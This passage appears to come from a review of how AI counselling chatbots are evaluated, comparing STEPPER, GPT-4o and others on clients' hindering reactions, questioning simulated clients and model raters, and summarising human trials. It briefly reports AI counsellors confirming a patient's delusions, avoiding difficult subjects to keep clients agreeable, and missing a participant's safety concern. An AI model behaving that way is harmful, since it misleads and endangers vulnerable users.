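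However, CBT training did not guarantee good scores. CBT-LLM had the worst averages of any model in the study, at 2.71 for helpful reactions and 2.65 for hindering ones. It also had the highest discomfort (2.69) and stuckness (3.11). Translation and its single-turn training may account for much of this, but both are common in products adapted from another language or purpose.

Preference tuning made little difference. Every hindering score fell, but by no more than 0.08. The score for realising something new also fell, from 3.91 to 3.83, as did the score for being clearer about problems or goals, from 4.07 to 3.95. Changes this small could be due to chance. STEPPER had most of its advantage over the other models before tuning.

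Tuned STEPPER's four hindering scores are all within 0.1 of the real clients' averages in the SRS-3-B study. This doesn't show that STEPPER is about as good as a human therapist, because its scores are one model's estimates for first conversations with invented people, while the real clients were describing their own therapy, which most had attended several times.

### Checking the averages

Lee and colleagues say that the questionnaire has nine helpful items and five hindering ones. The SRS-3-B has ten helpful items and four hindering ones, and the paper's own list of items also marks only four as hindering. Readers can work out which division the paper used from the averages it publishes for individual items.

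GPT-4o's averages for the ten helpful statements total 32.89, or 3.29 per statement, and its averages for the four hindering statements total 7.47, or 1.87 per statement. The published figures are 3.29 and 1.86, and the small difference is presumably due to rounding. The obvious candidate for a fifth hindering statement is the ambiguous one about feeling distanced from certain thoughts or feelings, but counting it as hindering would give GPT-4o 3.40 and 1.96, which don't match the published figures. The other models' totals also fit ten helpful and four hindering statements to within 0.01, so the mistake is in the description and doesn't affect the scores.

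GPT-4o estimated that clients felt more distanced after sessions with tuned STEPPER (2.82) than after those with GPT-4o itself (2.31). If the distance statement had counted as hindering, tuned STEPPER's advantage in hindering reactions would have fallen from 0.20 to about 0.06. Neither classification shows whether these clients had gained a useful distance from a thought or were avoiding a painful feeling.

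### Resistant and engaged clients

The client's manner affected the scores at least as much as the choice of counsellor did. Each pair of figures in the next table shows the average for helpful reactions, then the average for hindering ones.

| Counsellor | Engaged clients | Withdrawn clients | Resistant clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.60 / 1.58 | 3.16 / 1.83 | 3.02 / 2.26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.51 / 1.82 | 3.09 / 2.08 | 2.81 / 2.55 |
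| SMILECHAT | 3.31 / 1.97 | 2.90 / 2.18 | 2.67 / 2.83 |
| LLAMA-PSYCH8K | 3.74 / 1.55 | 3.28 / 1.91 | 3.12 / 2.15 |
| CAMEL | 3.61 / 1.72 | 3.15 / 1.91 | 3.16 / 2.14 |
| STEPPER before tuning | 3.88 / 1.54 | 3.56 / 1.71 | 3.48 / 1.95 |
| Tuned STEPPER | 3.93 / 1.43 | 3.54 / 1.67 | 3.48 / 1.95 |

Every counsellor did better with engaged clients than with resistant ones. GPT-4o scored better with engaged clients than tuned STEPPER did with resistant ones. A developer could therefore make almost any of these counsellors look good by testing it mainly on engaged clients.

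GPT-4o's hindering score was also further above tuned STEPPER's with resistant clients (0.31 higher) than with engaged clients (0.15 higher). With engaged clients, GPT-4o was as helpful as CAMEL and caused fewer bad reactions, but with resistant clients CAMEL was slightly more helpful and caused slightly fewer bad reactions. Tuning made no difference to STEPPER's scores with resistant clients, even though Lee and colleagues meant it to make the model more empathetic.

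These figures combine all the hindering statements. The article doesn't break down discomfort by type of client, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o also scored low on discomfort with the sceptical and defensive clients, who seem the most likely to object to a suggestion. It also doesn't separate over-compliant clients from the rest of the resistant group, and a counsellor might score well with them only because they never complain.

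### Gemini and three experts as judges

GPT-4o mini wrote most of the training dialogues, and GPT-4o filtered them, chose the preferred replies, played the clients and estimated their reactions. Lee and colleagues recognised that STEPPER might have learned to suit GPT-4o in particular, so they ran another comparison with Gemini 2.0 Flash as both client and judge. Its judgements favoured tuned STEPPER over GPT-4o, LLAMA-PSYCH8K and CAMEL.

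That makes it less likely that STEPPER's overall lead depended on GPT-4o doing the rating. But Gemini chose the better of two counsellors, and the team doesn't report Gemini's scores for the individual SRS-3-B statements, so the repeat doesn't show whether another rater would also find less discomfort with GPT-4o. If Gemini's clients came from the same kind of profiles, they would also have had automatic thoughts for STEPPER to uncover.

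For a further comparison, Lee and colleagues hired three mental health professionals through the freelancing website Upwork to judge transcripts. They used 150 sample dialogues to compare tuned STEPPER with the same three models. The experts saw two transcripts for the same client, labelled only as Model A and Model B, and chose the better one or declared a tie on each of six skills. They then said which counsellor they would prefer for that client.

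Overall, the experts preferred STEPPER. Its advantage was clearest in CBT skills such as exploring the client's thoughts and selecting a strategy, and it was also competitive in interpersonal skill. The experts' overall choice was most closely related to their judgements of guidance, strategy and how specific the counsellor's replies were, and less closely to interpersonal skill. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that precise guidance matters more in therapy than empathy alone.

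A simpler explanation for the weak link with interpersonal skill is that the four counsellors in this comparison differed little in it. GPT-4o rated them all between 5.63 and 5.85 out of 6. If the experts also found them about equally warm, warmth could hardly have affected which one they preferred, however much it matters to clients. The link might have been much stronger if the comparison had included a cold or clumsy counsellor.

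Clients may also have different priorities from the experts. In the studies that Timulak reviewed, clients were more likely than therapists to single out moments of reassurance, so a panel of clients might have given more weight to support, on which GPT-4o scored high. The experts' judgments are good evidence that STEPPER follows CBT more closely than the other models, but weaker evidence of how a client would feel afterwards, because the experts never rated feeling stuck, discomfort or any other reaction to a session.

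### Newer general-purpose models

Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. No published study seems to have repeated the SRS-3-B comparison with their successors, but two 2026 studies used related measures.

Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clients Stop Following*, tested 19 AI counsellors, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, CAMEL and several versions of their own model, STREAMS. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 are no longer the latest models either, but they are much more recent than GPT-4o. The team suspected that most simulated clients give in after a few turns, which makes any agreeable counsellor look effective, so they built a more stubborn client. Before each reply, the model playing the client compares the counsellor's message with a written list of the client's beliefs, and it is likely to resist if the message seems to confirm what the client already fears about counselling.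 DeepSeek-V3.2 played 30 of these clients and rated the transcripts, and it was also one of the counsellors tested.

The general-purpose models scored well above the models trained for counselling. With resistant clients, GPT-5.4 scored 9.34 on a client rating that appears to run to 10, and the other three general-purpose models scored between 7.22 and 7.85. CAMEL scored 5.06, and the best of the 11 existing counselling models scored 6.04.

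Qin and colleagues call this rating the SRS, but it is a different measure from the SRS-3-B. They took it from *PsychEval* (2026), a set of tests in which SRS stands for Session Rating Scale and a language model fills in the form from the transcript. That form is mainly about the working alliance. GPT-4o had already scored well for making clients feel understood, and the new scores don't directly measure stuckness, feeling worse or discomfort with a suggestion.

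The ranking for CBT skill also reversed. GPT-4o had rated CAMEL far above itself for strategy. In the newer study, DeepSeek gave GPT-5.4 an overall CBT score of 9.33 and CAMEL 4.70. General-purpose models may have become much better at CBT in the meantime. But the simulated clients, the rater and the scoring also differed, so it's impossible to say how much of the reversal is due to the models.

Client resistance lowered GPT-4o's performance more than CAMEL's in the earlier study, but in the later study it affected CAMEL more than GPT-5.4. CAMEL's client rating dropped from 7.74 with cooperative clients to 5.06 with resistant ones, while GPT-5.4's fell only from 9.65 to 9.34. Qin and colleagues don't consider this a success for GPT-5.4, because they think the general-purpose models kept clients cooperative by avoiding difficult subjects.

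In DeepSeek's other ratings of the same sessions, GPT-5.4 had the highest client rating of the session among all 19 counsellors, but also the lowest score for the client's mood and the highest for depressive symptoms. These scores don't have to contradict each other, because a person can value a conversation and still leave it sad. Or GPT-5.4's clients may have talked more openly about their distress, and DeepSeek may have counted this as a sign of worse health. In either case, a high session rating can't replace the client's response to the SRS-3-B statement about feeling worse.

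Qin and colleagues say that human ratings contradict the high scores of models that avoid resistance. The ratings can't establish this for general-purpose models, because none of the six counsellors that the four CBT practitioners assessed was a general-purpose model working alone.

Two of the six combined GPT-5.4 with a planning component from STREAMS that picked a strategy for each reply. The practitioners gave their highest marks to the one whose planner was also trained through reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good choices. It came first for handling resistance, keeping to the client's main problem and making progress. But adding this planner lowered DeepSeek's estimate of client satisfaction from 9.34, for GPT-5.4 alone, to 6.70. The practitioners did not judge GPT-5.4 alone, so we can't tell from their marks whether the planner improved the counselling.

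In the other study, *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) looked for harm over several sessions. They simulated 369 sessions between six AI agents, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, and 15 invented patients with alcohol problems. The simulation scored each patient's internal states, such as hopelessness and confidence in their own abilities, from 1 to 5 and updated the scores in response to what the AI agent said. These scores are closer to the SRS-3-B's "feeling worse" than a rating of the alliance is. The team treats a rise in hopelessness as a warning sign rather than harm in itself.

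Clients might never report some of the failures they found as hindering reactions. For example, the AI agent confirmed a patient's delusions in some sessions. That client could well feel understood, comfortable with the counsellor's suggestions and no worse than before, and would then give the session good scores on every SRS-3-B statement about those reactions.

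## Whether a language model can answer for a client

In the test by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o played the client and also filled in the client's questionnaire. The questionnaire answers may be wrong even if the simulated client is realistic, or they may accurately describe a client who was happy only because the simulation was too agreeable. Researchers have tested both the simulated clients and the ratings, but mostly in separate studies, and they have paid more attention to the working alliance and to realism than to negative reactions.

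### An early test of both replacements

Wang and colleagues tried to check both for ClientCAST, their method of simulating clients from real counselling transcripts. They used 300 sessions from public online videos, 213 labelled high quality and 87 low quality. Each client's profile covered eight traits and could include any of 61 symptoms. Four models played these clients in new conversations and were given the original transcripts so that they could copy each client's way of speaking.

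To check whether the simulated clients stayed in character, the team extracted a second profile from each new conversation and compared it with the first. The table shows recall, roughly the share of the original symptoms or trait levels that appeared again.

| Model playing the client | Symptoms | All traits | Resistance to the therapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | .86 | .78 | .82 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | .77 | .71 | .70 |
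| GPT-3.5 | .84 | .59 | .46 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | .68 | .58 | .42 |

The clients played by Llama kept their level of resistance almost as well as their symptoms, but those played by GPT-3.5 and Mixtral did not. Resistance had only three levels, so a recall of .42 or .46 is not far above what guessing could achieve. The team still used GPT-3.5 as one of the two client models in the final version of ClientCAST, because its clients tended to be resilient and Llama's tended to be sensitive.

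The therapist may be partly responsible for the lost traits, since people behave differently with different therapists. In a small trial, research assistants played the therapist in ten conversations, and the clients' traits matched their profiles better than when a model was the therapist. But people also wrote the second profiles in that trial, which could explain some of the improvement.

For the other check, the simulated client read the original session between two people and answered five standard questionnaires about it. Its scores for session outcome and alliance clearly separated high-quality sessions from low-quality ones, especially when the model was Claude or Llama, but its scores for how positive and how emotionally aroused the client felt did not. Wang and colleagues find this reasonable because good therapy can be unpleasant at the time. The models' explanations for their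 scores were more revealing, with more anger and much more frequent complaints about the therapist after low-quality sessions.

This support is weaker than it seems, because the quality labels reflect the principles of motivational interviewing rather than what the clients thought. Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. A model could separate the two groups by recognising good technique, even if it couldn't predict how the clients felt.

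ClientCAST also provides little information about negative reactions in particular. One of its questionnaires includes three items on whether counselling hurt the client, had a negative impact on their life or tended to leave them miserable. ClientCAST reverses the scores for these items and averages them with 13 others to get the outcome score, so a counsellor that upset clients but taught them something could still score well.

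### Clients who give way too easily

Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, asked clinicians to judge simulated clients directly. Behavioural activation is a treatment for depression in which people plan activities likely to improve their mood. The team instructed GPT-4o to lead users aged 14 to 29 through a single session. Before testing it on young people, they ran 48 sessions in which GPT-4o also played the users. These artificial users were based on four case descriptions used to train therapists, and varied in traits such as openness to suggestions and willingness to disclose personal information.

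Ten clinicians, two of them licensed psychotherapists and the rest advanced trainees, read the transcripts. They learned only in an interview afterwards that the users were artificial. On scales from 0 to 6, they gave the users an average of 2.75 for authenticity and 1.23 for difficulty. They found the background stories plausible but thought the users complied too readily, especially when the chatbot asked them to think of enjoyable activities. One clinician said real patients usually begin by saying they don't know any.

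Cooperative users can hide a chatbot's weaknesses. In Kuhlmeier and colleagues' study, the chatbot averaged 4.03 out of 6 for delivering the treatment properly, but its ratings were consistently low in two sessions where the user was less cooperative. One user kept asking for general self-help advice, and the other kept asking what to do if a suggestion didn't help. The chatbot answered these questions and lost track of the exercise. The researchers acknowledge that cooperative users may have inflated the ratings.

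Other studies found similar behaviour. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), experts reviewed 12 conversations between a simulated client and peer supporters, who offer emotional support but aren't therapists. The experts considered eight conversations natural. But most of the experts found the client's replies too polished, and they expected a real client to hesitate or resist instead of becoming "positive and happy" within 11 minutes. The experts' realism ratings hardly correlated (.18) with those of the peer supporters who had talked to the client, so one panel's judgment of realism may not be very reliable.

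*Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) reports that language models playing clients disclosed their problems sooner and in a more orderly way than people playing clients. The human role-players took longer to clarify what was wrong and needed more guidance from the counsellor. An AI counsellor that is poor at drawing people out would therefore have an easier time with a simulated client. The people in this study were acting too, so real clients may differ from both groups.

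Raters also have little to judge when a client never resists. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts and four model raters scored 18 Japanese counselling sessions in which AI played both counsellor and client. The simulated clients showed little resistance or ambivalence, and the experts agreed especially poorly on how well the counsellor had dealt with the client's arguments against changing. Discomfort with suggestions is hard to judge for the same reason, because a client who accepts everything gives no sign of which suggestions were badly chosen.

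Some results are more favourable. In *DiaCBT* (2025), three experts rated simulated clients as very accurate in reflecting the thoughts and beliefs in their profiles, but this doesn't show whether a real person would give in so soon. In *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025), experts compared simulated and real sessions for six clients. A better simulation method made the simulated clients considerably more realistic, but still less realistic than the real ones.

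Clients that comply too readily would probably lower some counsellors' discomfort scores more than others'. The effect would be larger for a counsellor that makes many suggestions than for one that mostly sympathises, because sympathy gives a client little to object to. In Lee and colleagues' test, this error would have favoured the CBT models, yet GPT-4o still had the lowest discomfort score. Compliant clients are therefore unlikely to explain GPT-4o's advantage on that statement, and they may have made the gap look smaller than it would be with real people. Lee and colleagues told some of their clients to be defensive or sceptical, but they report no expert ratings of how realistic these clients were.

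### Reading a client's answers from a transcript

The best evidence on whether a language model can answer for a client comes from real clients who had filled in a questionnaire themselves. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, used 793 text-based sessions between 82 clients and professional counsellors on a Chinese online platform. After each session, the client completed a 12-item version of the Working Alliance Inventory, answering each item from 1 to 5. The researchers asked several language models to predict those answers from the transcript. They also trained their own model, CARE, on clients' answers and expert-edited explanations, and tested it on clients left out of the training data.

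The table compares the predictions with the clients' answers using correlation and squared error. Correlation shows whether a rater puts the sessions in roughly the right order, from worst to best. Squared error shows how far the rater's scores are from the clients' scores, so lower is better. The last row is a benchmark calculated from the spread of the clients' answers. It is the squared error of a rater who gives every session the clients' average score.

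| Rater | Correlation: goals / tasks / bond | Squared error: goals / tasks / bond |
|---|---|---|
| The client's counsellor | .30 / .30 / .22 | 1.36 / 1.61 / 1.24 |
| GPT-4o | .43 / .48 / .37 | 2.03 / 1.62 / 0.97 |
| CARE | .52 / .50 / .46 | 1.00 / 1.05 / 0.70 |
| The same average every time | none | 1.04 / 1.12 / 0.86 |

GPT-4o's scores had higher correlations with the clients' answers than the counsellors' did, and these correlations were moderate by the standards of such research. But on all three parts of the alliance, its scores were further from the clients' than the constant average was, with about twice the error on goals. GPT-4o can therefore give some indication of which sessions clients preferred, but it predicts their actual scores poorly. Even CARE, which was trained on clients' answers, was only slightly closer to their scores than the constant average was on goals and tasks.

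Li and colleagues conclude that CARE is better than counsellors at judging the alliance from the client's perspective. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the counsellors, because their version of the form asked for their own view of the relationship, while the models had to predict the client's view. A counsellor who thought the work was going badly but knew the client was delighted would have looked like a poor judge of the client's view. CARE's figures may also be a little too high, because the team chose the best version of the model using the same sessions they used to report its results.

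The inventory has no statements about feeling stuck, feeling worse or being uncomfortable with a suggestion. Its nearest equivalent to a complaint on the SRS-3-B is a low score for tasks. One client who gave a low task score had said in the session that they still didn't know what to do. That resembles a guidance deficit, and a rater can find it in the transcript because the client said it. Discomfort may be harder to detect because a client can feel it and still agree to the plan, but this is a guess that Li and colleagues' data can't test.

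People also find reactions harder to read than other features of a conversation. In *Are you an AI?* (2026), human annotators and GPT-4o labelled crisis-counselling conversations in which the client suspected that the counsellor was a machine. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Two people reached .87 on how the counsellor had responded to the suspicion but only .47 on how the client had reacted afterwards. GPT-4o's agreement with people was .89 and .53, respectively. So GPT-4o agreed with human readers about as well as they agreed with each other, but nobody asked the clients what they felt, and human readers are an uncertain standard for that.

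Another approach is to test the same counsellors with both simulated clients and people. *Reframe Your Life Story* (2025) did this with GPT-4o clients based on 260 real profiles and with 200 human participants, 20 for each system. This can show whether both tests favour the same counsellor, but not whether a model would have answered as a particular participant did, because the simulated clients were based on other people and had different conversations.

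### Hidden feelings and familiar styles

Li and colleagues examined some of CARE's mistakes and found that the model relied too heavily on polite words. One client arrived late and left early but wrote politely, and CARE predicted a high level of respect between client and counsellor. Another client said at first that earlier sessions had helped, then gave minimal replies and stopped taking part in the activities. CARE gave the early praise too much weight. Both transcripts contained signs of trouble that a careful reader might have noticed.

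Some feelings don't show in the dialogue. In Lee and colleagues' test, GPT-4o had to base each score on concrete cues there, so it had no grounds for a high discomfort score if a client hid the feeling completely, as one of the over-compliant clients might.

The simulated clients from Lee and colleagues, who instruct the model to write both the client's private thoughts and spoken words at every turn, could help to measure this error. Researchers could have one model rate the spoken conversation and another rate the conversation with the thoughts included, then compare the discomfort scores. The comparison would show how much the rater misses under controlled conditions, but only for concealment as a language model imagines it. Lee and colleagues report no such comparison.

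A more serious example comes from Kuhlmeier and colleagues' study, where the descriptions of severely depressed users included suicidal thoughts, but no user explicitly mentioned them in any of the 48 sessions. The chatbot therefore never had to use its crisis instructions. The clinicians gave its messages an average of 5.90 out of 6 for safety, but that score doesn't measure how the chatbot would have responded if a user had disclosed suicidal thoughts.

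A language model used as a rater may also give higher scores to the style of its own model family. Kuhlmeier and colleagues warn that using GPT-4o on both sides may have made the conversations unusually smooth, with fewer misunderstandings and less resistance, but they didn't test other models. When Lee and colleagues repeated their test with Gemini, they changed the client and the judge at the same time and didn't include Gemini as a counsellor, so they couldn't tell whether Gemini scores a Gemini counsellor higher.

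The scores from their main test are some evidence that GPT-4o doesn't favour itself on everything, since it estimated that its own clients felt more stuck and less helped than CAMEL's. It could still have a narrower bias. For example, it might rate its own gentle way of making suggestions as comfortable when a person would find it vague or irritating. To test for this, researchers would need to have models from several families rate the same transcripts, then compare their ratings with human clients' answers.

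Researchers have measured excessive compliance more directly than the other errors, using expert ratings. Li and colleagues measured a rater's overall error in rating the alliance, but not how much of it was due to concealment. None of the studies described here compared a model's ratings of stuckness, feeling worse or discomfort with the client's own answers.

### Simulated scores beside human averages

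Without such a test, the obvious comparison is between GPT-4o's estimates and the answers of the 265 human clients who completed the SRS-3-B for Řiháček and colleagues. The table shows the clients' averages beside GPT-4o's estimates for four of the AI counsellors. Standard deviations, in brackets, show how widely people's answers varied.

| Reaction | Human clients | GPT-4o | CAMEL | Tuned STEPPER | CBT-LLM |
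|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic stuckness | 1.96 (1.18) | 2.49 | 2.20 | 1.91 | 3.11 |
| Intervention discomfort | 1.73 (1.04) | 1.48 | 2.05 | 1.71 | 2.69 |
| Emotional deterioration | 1.34 (0.83) | 1.70 | 1.57 | 1.44 | 2.31 |
| Guidance deficit | 1.51 (0.96) | 1.80 | 1.81 | 1.58 | 2.48 |

The simulated scores are all within about half a point of the human averages, except CBT-LLM's. For CAMEL, tuned STEPPER and CBT-LLM, the four complaints rank in the same order as in the human ratings, with stuckness highest and feeling worse lowest. With GPT-4o or Gemini as the counsellor, discomfort drops from second place to last. The rater has evidently not made a gross error, such as rating every client as miserable or content.

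But the human clients' scores describe a remembered session of continuing therapy with a person, while the simulated clients' scores describe a first conversation with a machine. Real clients rating a first session with an AI counsellor might give quite different average scores from either group.

The simulated averages also depend on the mix of engaged and resistant clients. Human clients' ratings of the four hindering statements averaged about 1.64. A researcher could bring GPT-4o's average close to that by including more engaged clients, without making any client or rating more accurate.

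Two groups can also have the same average with different sets of scores. At least half of the human clients answered "not at all" to the discomfort statement, and a minority with higher scores raised the average to 1.73. A model rater could get almost the same average by giving most sessions a 2, but it would miss both the clients who felt no discomfort and the few who felt a lot. Lee and colleagues publish averages but not the spread of the scores, so readers can't check whether this happened.

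### Reasons to simulate anyway

Simulation has advantages over a more realistic test. Wang and colleagues' main argument was that it spares people from harmful replies. Kuhlmeier and colleagues' chatbot, for example, accepted an evening nap as an activity for a depressed user without checking whether it was a good idea. It also explained poorly how rewards help people keep to a plan, and often gave only vague instructions for tracking how activities affected mood. The team found these faults before any young person with depression had used the system. After changing the instructions given to the chatbot, they can run the same artificial users again to check whether the faults are gone and whether new ones have appeared.

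A simulated client also lets every counsellor talk to the same client, whereas in a study with people one counsellor may get more talkative or less distressed volunteers. Comparing counsellors under the same conditions also cancels out rating errors that are the same for all of them. If a model rater scores discomfort 0.3 points too low for every counsellor, the differences between counsellors are still correct. The differences are wrong only if the error varies between counsellors, as it would if the rater missed more discomfort after polite conversations than after blunt ones.

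Two conversations that start from the same client profile may still go differently, because the models choose their words partly at random and each reply changes what follows. Kuhlmeier and colleagues didn't repeat sessions with the same user, so they can't say how much of the difference between sessions was due to chance.

Simulated users are most convincing in tests that don't depend on guessing anyone's feelings. For their next evaluation, Kuhlmeier and colleagues propose scripts in which the simulated user moves from vague hopelessness to explicit suicidal thoughts, with the correct response decided in advance. The user doesn't have to be lifelike in every respect, because the researchers would only check whether the chatbot refers the user to emergency help at the right point. If the chatbot fails, no one in danger receives its reply.

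## Controlled studies with human clients

Researchers have asked people in randomised trials and smaller experiments how talking to an AI counsellor left them feeling. These studies did not report SRS-3-B scores, so they provide no human ratings to compare with GPT-4o's estimates of stuckness and discomfort. Most of the studies measured whether clients found the chatbot supportive, relevant or easy to use. The clearest accounts of negative reactions come from interviews with a few students.

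### Amanda, a chatbot for relationship problems

Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot called Amanda with a writing exercise in *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*. Amanda is GPT-4o with a written instruction to act as a relationship therapist, reflect what the client has said, ask one question at a time and give no advice for at least ten exchanges. The researchers recruited people online who had a specific problem with their partner. By random assignment, 130 of them talked to Amanda once, for 20 to 30 minutes, and 128 spent a similar time writing about a recent conflict, partly from the viewpoint of a neutral third party.

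Immediately afterwards, Amanda's clients rated its usability at 4.19 out of 5 and the working alliance at 4.75 out of 6. They also rated statements about its therapeutic skills from 1 to 5. High scores on the last two statements in the table are unfavourable.

| Statement about Amanda, in brief | Average (1–5) |
|---|---|
| I did not feel judged | 4.59 |
| Its tone was very supportive | 4.46 |
| The solutions it suggested suited the issue | 4.31 |
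| I felt listened to | 4.30 |
| It made me feel comfortable | 4.12 |
| It explored the issue in depth | 3.67 |
| It gave me new insights or perspectives | 3.64 |
| Its responses were repetitive | 3.15 |
| Its responses felt too generic | 2.78 |

Amanda's clients reported more support than insight, rating feeling listened to 0.66 points higher than gaining insight. GPT-4o's simulated clients had shown the same pattern, but so did clients of human therapists in the SRS-3-B study, who rated feeling understood 0.91 points higher than realising something new. The questionnaires are worded differently, so the exact gaps mean little, but Amanda's moderate insight score is not good evidence that it offered less insight than a human therapist would.

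Clients did not rate any statements about feeling stuck or worse. The statements closest to discomfort with what the chatbot suggested were about suitable solutions and feeling comfortable. Both averaged above 4, though at least one person gave the lowest rating for comfort. Clients also rated their distress about the problem on a seven-point scale. The average fell from 3.92 before the session to 3.57 after it and 3.20 two weeks later, but some clients' distress may have risen.

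The writing group improved about as much. Across the two groups, 13 of 14 measures of relationships and well-being improved over time. The Amanda group did better on only one measure, the habit of withdrawing when a partner makes demands, and that difference had disappeared two weeks later. The study had no untreated group, so we can't tell whether either activity caused the improvement. Vowels and colleagues asked the writing group ten similar questions about their exercise but left the answers out of the article, so we can't compare Amanda's ratings with theirs.

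The ratings also didn't capture a failure that clients might not notice. The researchers found three possible safety concerns in the transcripts, and Amanda explored only one. It didn't address the safety of a participant who felt "like just giving up".

### The same chatbot, introduced as a person

Clients' beliefs about their counsellor also affect their ratings. *Attitudes towards AI counseling* (Keung and So, 2025) studied 110 adults in Hong Kong who each had a 50-minute text conversation in Cantonese about something that troubled them. The counsellor was always the same GPT-4 chatbot, which used some CBT techniques. A coin toss decided whether the researchers described it as a human or an AI. They slowed the chatbot's replies to the speed of a person reading and typing, so that clients would believe it when told the counsellor was human.

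Participants then answered, on a scale from 1 to 10, four questions adapted from the Session Rating Scale and a fifth about whether another session was deserved. Keung and So then told the truth to the 55 people they had deceived, who answered the questions again.

| Question, in brief | Believed it was human | Same people, after learning it was an AI | Knew from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt heard, understood and respected | 7.53 | 7.00 | 6.55 |
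| Worked on what I wanted to talk about | 7.64 | 6.89 | 6.58 |
| The approach was a good fit for me | 6.93 | 6.64 | 6.24 |
| Overall satisfaction | 7.22 | 6.76 | 6.45 |
| Another session deserved | 6.29 | 5.76 | 5.89 |
| Average | 7.12 | 6.61 | 6.34 |

People who believed their counsellor was human gave ratings 0.78 points higher than those who knew it was an AI, a difference of about half a standard deviation. (The figure of 1.55 given with this result in the article is the standard deviation, not the effect size.) When the first group learned it was an AI, their ratings fell by 0.51 points. The biggest drop was on whether the counsellor had worked on what the client wanted to talk about, even though that question was about the conversation, which hadn't changed.

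Annoyance at the deception might explain some of the drop, but people who had known all along gave similarly low ratings. The slow replies might also have mattered, since a pause that seems thoughtful in a person can be irritating in a machine. Keung and So attribute the difference to "perceptual fear", their term for a biased and overly negative view of what AI can do. Fear seems a doubtful explanation, because participants' anxiety about AI was not significantly related to their ratings. They may just have valued a person's attention more than a machine's.

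Participants' ratings of their own stress followed a different pattern, falling from 6.42 to 5.75 among those who believed the counsellor was human and not rising again when they learned it was an AI. Among those who already knew, stress fell from 6.45 to 5.91. The study had no group without counselling, so the conversation may not have caused these falls. Once both groups knew the counsellor was an AI, they rated it 4.65 and 4.40 on a scale from 1 ("very harmful") to 7 ("very helpful"), not far from neutral.

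The label alone could produce a difference of half a standard deviation, which is a reason not to compare clients' ratings of a chatbot directly with average ratings of human therapists. Comparing two chatbots avoids this problem if clients know that both are machines. Keung and So did not ask about feeling stuck, feeling worse or being uncomfortable with a suggestion, and the label might affect those reactions differently. For example, a client may feel less uncomfortable with a machine's suggestion because it is easier to refuse than a person's.

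### Students who felt worse after CBT exercises

Kian, Zong and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of hindering reactions in *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises*. They divided 38 students at an American university into groups that did CBT exercises at home with a small talking robot (14 students), a chatbot (12) or ordinary worksheets (12). The students did the exercises daily for eight days, then as often as they liked for another seven. Sessions typically took five to seven minutes. The robot and the chatbot both ran on GPT-3.5, a much older model than GPT-4o, with a short instruction to act as a therapist using a particular technique.

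In interviews afterwards, most of the chatbot group said they appreciated it. But two students felt disheartened because the chatbot didn't seem to care about what they were saying. One student found it "too abrupt" and thought it was only trying to draw out negative emotions. Another reported leaving sessions "more upset" after thinking about issues that hadn't been on their mind, which would probably count as emotional deterioration on the SRS-3-B. Some students wanted the chatbot to take the lead in suggesting ways to cope, a complaint that resembles a guidance deficit.

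Such reactions also occurred with the worksheets and the robot. One student felt stressed after using the worksheets because the exams and assignments were still there, and some robot users felt lower after thinking about their problems. The exercises ask people to concentrate on something upsetting, so they would probably make some people feel worse in any format. Seeming not to care is a problem more specific to conversation, because people don't expect sympathy from a worksheet. Some robot users also felt disregarded.

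The students also rated their anxiety just before and after each session and completed a questionnaire on general psychological distress on the first and last days. The two measures gave quite different results.

| Method | Days, out of the first eight, on which anxiety fell significantly during the session | General distress after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 5 | Fell by 8.8 points |
| Chatbot | 2 | No significant change |
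| Worksheets | 0 | Fell by 17.8 points |

The students who used worksheets got the least immediate relief but had the largest fall in distress. This fits the earlier example of Nadia, whose frightening sessions helped her travel again, but the evidence is weak. Kian and colleagues tested each group's change in distress separately, and a significant fall in one group but not in another doesn't prove that the groups differed. With so few students, the chatbot result is compatible with anything from an average rise of about 11 points to an average fall of about 15. The chatbot group also started with the lowest distress, at 53.5 compared with 64.1 for worksheets and 67.4 for the robot, so it had less room to improve.

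In the optional week, students used the chatbot on an average of 3.7 days, the robot on 2.1 and the worksheets on 1.1. These differences could be due to chance. The chatbot group, which had the highest average use, was also the only one without a significant improvement, which suggests that continued use is not proof of benefit.

### Purpose-built systems against general-purpose chatbots

In Lee and colleagues' simulation, a model trained for CBT was more helpful than general-purpose chatbots given a short instruction. Trials with people have had less consistent results. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatMind, an app that leads users through structured sessions focused on finding solutions, with ordinary ChatGPT and with no treatment. The 147 participants were adults from several English-speaking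 countries, and those in the two chatbot groups were supposed to have nine sessions over three weeks. The ChatGPT group talked to it about whatever was bothering them, as if to an AI therapist.

Depression, measured with the common PHQ-9 questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 27, fell more in both chatbot groups than in the untreated group, by 2.67 points with ChatMind and 2.47 with ChatGPT. Both figures are below the about 3.3 points that researchers usually regard as the smallest important improvement. Changes in anxiety, well-being and a second measure of depression were not significant. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* similarly reports a benefit for depression in ten studies but no significant benefit for anxiety in eight.

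The two chatbots differed by 0.19 points on the PHQ-9, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.20 in ChatGPT's. The trial could therefore have missed a difference about as large as the benefit of either chatbot, so it doesn't show that they work equally well.

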